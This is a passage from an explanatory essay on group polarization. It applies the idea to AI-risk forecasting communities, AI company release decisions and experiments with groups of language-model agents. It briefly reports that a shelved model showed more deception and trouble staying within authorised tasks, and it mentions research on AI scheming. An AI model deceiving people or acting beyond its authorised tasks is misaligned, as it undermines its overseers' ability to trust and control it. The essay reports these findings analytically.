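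Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing so much. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They disagreed partly about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI, the concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

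One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. Participants might also want to agree with their group, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Neither project tests enclave deliberation, because both put people with opposing views together, exposing them to arguments they would not hear in an enclave. To test it, researchers would need to record the private estimates of people new to the subject, then randomly assign them to discuss AI with like-minded people, discuss it in a mixed group or read the same material alone. The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Longterm Wiki lists as a three-year project. Repeated forecasts from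 the same people could show whether their views drift, but researchers would also need to know who they had been talking to.

### Evidence, selection and the other camps

Self-selection could make a community more extreme even if none of its members changed their minds. Suppose five members put the risk at 5% and five put it at 25%, for an average of 15%. If three of the less worried members lose interest and leave, the average rises to about 19%. Something like this probably happens in AI safety, because people who find the danger vivid are more likely to join the field, stay in it and later decide which newcomers to fund.

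People may also have become more worried about AI because of new evidence, rather than because of their group's influence, and there has been plenty of such evidence. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but an AI did so that July. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and experts 24.6%.

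The early warnings from rationalists look right about how capable AI would become, but fast progress doesn't show that AI will cause extinction or another catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

Members also point out that they argue constantly and in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what a model's internal parts do) "misguided". Transformer also quotes a paper that warns of groupthink in research on AI "scheming" and compares that research to the mistakes of researchers who taught language to apes. These disagreements are good evidence against complete conformity. Cremer answered that the community welcomes small disagreements more readily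 than fundamental ones, and people can argue fiercely about research methods without questioning whether superhuman AI is coming soon.

Rationalists also value changing one's mind, which should help them correct errors, but only if they hear good counterarguments. They also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means following an argument to its conclusion and acting on it. If a group admires members for accepting startling conclusions, social comparison could push them towards more extreme ones.

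Much of this criticism applies equally to people who dismiss AI risk. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They were better than the experts at predicting what other participants would say, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many academics wrote off AI safety as a fringe interest until quite recently. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, may also encourage one another online, but there seems to be even less research on them. When members of a group think alike and talk mostly to one another, that is a reason to check their beliefs more carefully, whichever side they are on, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are false.

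### Risky shift in the boardroom

The worry about AI companies is that a leadership team may accept a risk that each member would refuse alone, because the members give one another reasons to go ahead and nobody feels personally responsible for the result. This is closer to the original risky shift.

Group polarization can lead a team to release a model that each member would have held back alone, but only if the team already leans towards risk. Suppose that four executives would each release a model only if it had at least a 95% chance of being safe. If discussion lowers their shared threshold to 90%, they would release a model with a 92% chance of being safe, which none of them would have released alone. If the team leans towards caution, discussion should raise the threshold.

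Diffusion of responsibility predicts a riskier choice whichever way the team initially leans, but it couldn't explain the cautious shifts in the early experiments. Wallach and colleagues found the largest shifts when three men chose together and one then answered for all of them, somewhat like a committee and its chief executive. But those men were risking their own small prizes. Most of the people a dangerous AI could harm have no part in the decision, and people may behave differently when strangers bear the risk.

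A company can also skew the arguments that its leaders hear. Former OpenAI staff told Transformer that policy, communications and legal employees search research papers for unflattering implications, and that claims about AI's benefits are held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. One said this affects which projects people are willing to take on. This review applies to publication rather than internal debate, but if it discourages staff from starting a study, leaders won't have the results when they make a release decision.

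The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to mean a close-knit group's desire for agreement that stops its members from properly examining the alternatives. Groupthink is a faulty way of making decisions that can lead to a cautious choice as easily as a risky one, whereas group polarization is a measured change in average opinion.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause under certain conditions whatever its rivals did. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement criticising the company cite this decision. The decision was a move towards greater risk, at least in the sense that Anthropic gave up a restraint on itself. But there appears to be no public record of what its leaders privately thought before they discussed it, and competition explains the decision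 just as well as group polarization does. Each leader could have concluded separately that a company that pauses alone gives up more when rivals are close behind, and protects the public less if they carry on.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

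This decision favored caution despite competitive pressure, so it counts against the idea that shared responsibility always makes leaders reckless. It is still consistent with group polarization, because discussion could have made an already worried team more worried. The leaders' earlier private views don't seem to be on record. There may also have been little shift to explain, since a team that applies a standard it set in advance has less to deliberate about.

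*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The article gives some individual opinions, but none from before the employees began discussing the matter and none from the people who make the final decision. If the leaders did release the models, that would show that leaders and staff disagreed, but not that the leaders had changed one another's minds.

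The report doesn't describe a final decision in either direction. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Competition could explain any pressure to release. The employees' fears may be a sensible response to models that have been hard to control in tests, and they may also have grown through conversations among worried colleagues, in which case the group polarized towards caution.

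A company could test this with fairly little effort by adapting Stoner's method. Before and after a release meeting, each leader would privately write down the minimum probability of the model being safe that they would require to release it, and the company would compare these answers with the threshold the group adopted. A few other executives could read the same documents without attending the meeting, to show how much of any change came from the documents. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it already requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, and this review would be a natural time to collect the answers.

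## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can record the private opinions of AI agents much more easily than those of AI executives. They can save every answer before and after a discussion, then repeat the discussion hundreds of times. The agents in these experiments are large language models (LLMs) that each have a role and can exchange messages. Most experiments measure whether agents agree or answer correctly, and only a few come close to testing whether a group becomes more extreme.

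### One round of debate

The most common set-up is multi-agent debate. Several agents first answer the same question separately and give their reasons. In each round, every agent receives all the latest answers, including its own, and writes an updated one. After the last round, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

According to *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023), once a model is confident in its first answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. The paper calls this "degeneration of thought". Researchers hoped that debate would fix this weakness of single models, because an agent that disagrees might raise the objection the first model missed.

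But agents that see one another's answers may simply move closer together, which isn't group polarization. Suppose three agents rate a proposal at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each moves halfway to the average of the other two. They end at 6.75, 7 and 7.25. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, but the average stays at 7, so P (movement towards the side the group already favoured) is zero. Further rounds would bring all three ratings to 7 without changing the average.

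A shift to an extreme needs some further cause, such as one-sided arguments or a bias in the model. Suppose the model is biased toward such proposals, which adds half a point to each final rating. The average rises to 7.5, and P is 0.05. The same bias would also raise the ratings of a group that started at 2, 3 and 4, giving it a P of −0.05. An experiment therefore has to start some groups on each side of the midpoint to distinguish group polarization from model bias.

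### Agreement and lost accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether debate makes answers more accurate. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three, in ten combinations, and gave them two rounds of debate on questions of common sense (CommonSenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). These four groups show the range of results, as the percentage of correct majority answers before and after debate:

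| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Compared with a vote on the agents' first answers, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common sense and in seven on general knowledge, but raised it in six on mathematics. Many of the changes were small, and each came from samples of only 100 questions. Voting is often a good method by itself. A single Llama agent scored 57.0% on common sense, a vote among three scored 63.0%, and debate then erased most of that gain.

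Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Switching can be reasonable when the other two agents are equally able, since their disagreement is some evidence that the answer is wrong, but it is a mistake when they are weaker models. Wynn and colleagues also promised the agents a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong. The experiment measured accuracy, and its questions have no scale on which a group could become more extreme. All three models are far weaker than the best ones available now.

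More recent models still lose information in group discussions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 discuss 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 issues from the news. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the most important facts had disappeared from every agent's latest response, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could communicate with each other. The agents' positions also became more alike.

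An agent that leaves out a fact hasn't necessarily forgotten it, and may still have access to it. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their answers to the news questions for three rounds without interacting, they dropped 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% when all of them could talk to one another. So discussion seems to cause most of the loss, but not all of it. The loss resembles what happened in the human groups choosing a marketing candidate, where members withheld information that didn't suit the front-runner.

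Wan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but made little difference to how many facts they kept. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents worked better. These groups kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a mixture of GPT versions. The researchers also tested groups on moral questions that a single model had answered correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19% of them wrong, but they could not have outperformed the single model, because the researchers had chosen only questions it got right. The study measured agreement, the survival of facts and, in this last test, accuracy, but not P.

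People lose good answers in discussion too. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 group chats of about three people each to groups of three LLM agents. The task was a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents ran on fairly small models, gpt-oss-20b and three sizes of Qwen3, and could speak, pass, change their answer or leave.

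Tak and colleagues measured accuracy and conformity in human groups and groups of AI agents. The average human score rose from 0.59 to 0.71 out of 1, and the AI groups gained between 0.02 and 0.12. Human groups finished below their best member's starting score 48% of the time, more often than any type of AI group did. But the agents followed their peers' choices more closely than people did, settled on a group answer earlier, and were less likely to mention a card that only one member had picked. Of the people who started with the right answer, 20% ended with a wrong one. Among agents, this share ranged from 12% in groups of gpt-oss-20b to 79% in groups of the smallest Qwen model. This wide variation between models makes it hard to generalize about AI agents.

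Conformity can produce group polarization if agents follow the majority instead of moving towards the average. Suppose that two agents support a proposal at 8 out of 10, one opposes it at 2 and one is neutral at 5. The average is 5.75. If the neutral agent joins the larger side at 8, the average rises to 6.5, although nobody who already had a view became more extreme. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that initially neutral agents tended to side with the larger group or with more intelligent agents, based on more than 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics. This finding measures conformity, which does not always polarize a group, since a neutral agent that follows a more intelligent minority would move the average towards the minority's view.

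### Do the groups become more extreme?

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of group polarization. It adapts Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment, in which French students' attitudes became more extreme after discussion. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings again. The researchers ran the experiment 24 times with different wordings, eight times each with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B.

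The ratings moved by an average of −0.09 points, slightly back towards the middle. The scale is six points long, so P is about −0.015. The standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points, so this shift is indistinguishable from zero. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, close to its starting average of 1.5. This looks like the averaging example, in which agents compromise and the mean stays the same.

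Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to every agent's instructions to see what would cause a shift. One version said that the agent found it easier to agree with an argument it had not heard before, as the persuasive arguments explanation suggests. Ratings rose by 0.19 points relative to runs without the sentence, but this could have been due to chance. Telling agents to say what they really thought produced two and a half times as much discussion but no clear change in opinion. The only shift the researchers could establish came from telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up, which lowered ratings by 0.23 points.

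This is good evidence that group polarization doesn't happen automatically among AI agents, but it's a limited test. The original runs averaged only 2.5 speaking turns per group of four, so some agents can't have spoken, and one-sided arguments had little opportunity to build up. Every group also started on the positive side, and the agent at 3 could only stay there or move down. One wording of the agents' profiles produced an average shift of −0.44, nearly five times the overall figure.

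Other experiments have found agents moving to extremes. In an early one, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), 100 agents discussed whether AI should have human rights. All the agents in a run used the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They started evenly spread over five positions, from "absolutely must give" to "absolutely must not give". In each of ten turns, every agent saw the opinions of five others and then updated its own.

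With a weak echo chamber, nearly all the GPT-4 agents ended up firmly against rights for AI. With a strong one, an average of 55 agents finished at that extreme and 45 at the other. But the rule for choosing partners made this outcome likely. In the strong version, if an agent was mildly on one side, a given agent at that side's extreme was nearly three times as likely to be its partner as a given neutral agent, and about 15 times as likely as one at the opposite extreme. An agent that averages its view with those of more extreme partners becomes more extreme, even if nobody makes a good argument.

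Ohagi measured the final spread of positions, which is closer to the distance between two camps than to P. P measures movement towards a group's initial side, but the whole population started exactly at the midpoint. The experiment shows that agents can split into extreme camps if a system keeps feeding them more extreme versions of their own views, as a badly designed recommendation algorithm might, but not that like-minded agents polarize whenever they talk.

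Political debates in smaller groups gave mixed results. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 agents the roles of Republicans, Democrats and a neutral American. The agents debated abortion, guns, immigration and climate over ten rounds, and another model, Mistral 7B, rated their attitudes from 1 to 7. Two agents from the same party rarely became more extreme when they debated only each other, as Taubenfeld and colleagues had also found in 2024. When a neutral agent joined them, attitudes intensified in three of the eight combinations of party and topic: immigration for Republicans, and guns and abortion for Democrats.

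Sunstein's account of enclaves would suggest the opposite, since the neutral agent should have supplied some opposing arguments. The likely reason is that agents don't always stay in character. Without a neutral agent, one of the two Republican agents often dropped its assigned views and argued against the other. The neutral agent seems to have kept them in their roles, so some of the apparent polarization may just be more consistent role-play. Republican agents also tended to move towards the Democrats' views when all three roles debated together, which suggests a bias in the models. Bandaru and colleagues measured the trend in each agent's attitude, which is close to P but not the same as the change in the group's average from before to after the debate.

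Groups of AI agents have shifted most consistently in one direction on moral dilemmas. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, to rate how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit more people. Each model answered alone, and copies of it also discussed the dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds before giving private final ratings. When the harm was direct and personal, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group as alone. Ratings of less personal harms, such as flipping a switch, didn't change significantly.

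All six models moved the same way, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. This isn't necessarily group polarization, because Keshmirian and colleagues didn't test whether the shift followed each model's initial lean. A model that goes from 3 to 3.5 out of 7, for example, has moved towards the middle. Saving more lives may simply be easier to argue for, as higher damages were for Sunstein's mock jurors. Some of the effect could also come from thinking for longer, since the models that answered alone didn't get six rounds to reconsider.

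Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, studied something closer to the original risky shift. They tested escalation of commitment, putting more money into a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive with $20 million to split between two divisions of a company. Acting alone, it gave an average of only $4.65 million to the division it had funded before, which had since done badly.

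The researchers then ran 500 discussions between pairs of agents. When the two were equals who decided together, they escalated in 99.2% of cases. When one decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2%. Diffusion of responsibility might explain the difference, since equals can share the blame. Or two equals might find it easier to approve the first plan than to argue for a new one.

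I would want to see this replicated before relying on it.

The published figures are inconsistent. The consumer products division's reported average share of the money is 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, which implies about 0.73 overall, but the reported overall figure is 0.487. The two shares are also identical to the escalation rates, so at least one column is probably wrong. Barkett and colleagues used a single model and didn't record each agent's view before the pair talked, so nobody can calculate P from their results.

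### How a small bias grows

A bias that is barely noticeable in one agent can decide the outcome in a large group. Suppose that each agent independently has a 55% chance of voting for option A over an equally good option B. A majority vote will choose A about 57% of the time with three agents, 84% with 101 and more than 99.9% with 1,001, even though each agent's bias stays the same.

Real agents also influence one another, so the outcome is harder to predict. Flint and colleagues (PNAS, 2026) studied groups of agents playing a simple coordination game. They found that interaction could strengthen a model's bias, override it, or create a bias that no single agent had shown. The effect of group size was nonlinear and differed between models.

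The discussion experiments also show signs of this. In 59% to 76% of cases in Wan and colleagues' study, the final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave on its own, even though the researchers had assigned the agents' starting positions. Ohagi's GPT-3.5 agents discussed whether master's graduates should take a doctorate or find a job. They all became neutral in Japanese but mostly favoured the doctorate in English. The agents started evenly spread in both languages, so the group's initial lean can't explain the difference.

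This kind of bias matters for safety whether or not it counts as group polarization. If a company replaces one agent with 1,000 copies, errors that all the copies share will not cancel out, though the company may expect them to. Mixing different models should help only if they have different biases.

### AI groups as stand-ins for people

Social scientists would like to use LLM agents to study human groups, because agents are cheap and researchers can repeat a simulation as often as they like. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao and colleagues (2025) connected thousands of agents in a simulated social network. The agents clustered with others that shared their views, and their opinions polarized in ways that resembled human behaviour.

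Human and AI groups can reach similar results through different processes. Like the AI groups, human groups become more willing to sacrifice one person for several, and Keshmirian and colleagues point to evidence that this happens because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. The AI models reached a similar result in different ways. GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so produced the best outcome. Tak and colleagues found that discussion raised average scores in both human and AI groups, but the agents conformed more than people did and shared less of the information that only one member had.

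Sometimes agents fail to reproduce even the final pattern seen in people. The agents in Liu and colleagues' version of the French student experiment did not polarize as the students had. Liu and colleagues also simulated a well-known experiment in which people contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish one another. Punishment kept human contributions high, but among the agents the share of decisions to contribute fell from 89% in the first three periods to 79% in the last three. About half of the punishments went to agents who were already giving at least the average.

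Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence saying that the agent disliked ending up with less than others, and half of them moved contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. A researcher who tried only one version could have confidently reported either result. People are sensitive to wording too, but an experiment on people at least studies the population it is meant to describe.

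For now, simulations are more useful for suggesting hypotheses about people than for testing them, and Liu and colleagues recommend using them this way. Whether agents resemble people matters much less when the subject is AI itself. If a company lets a group of agents approve a payment or change its software, an experiment on similar agents is direct evidence about that group. The experiment would still need to use the same models, instructions and group size, because the results so far depend heavily on all three.
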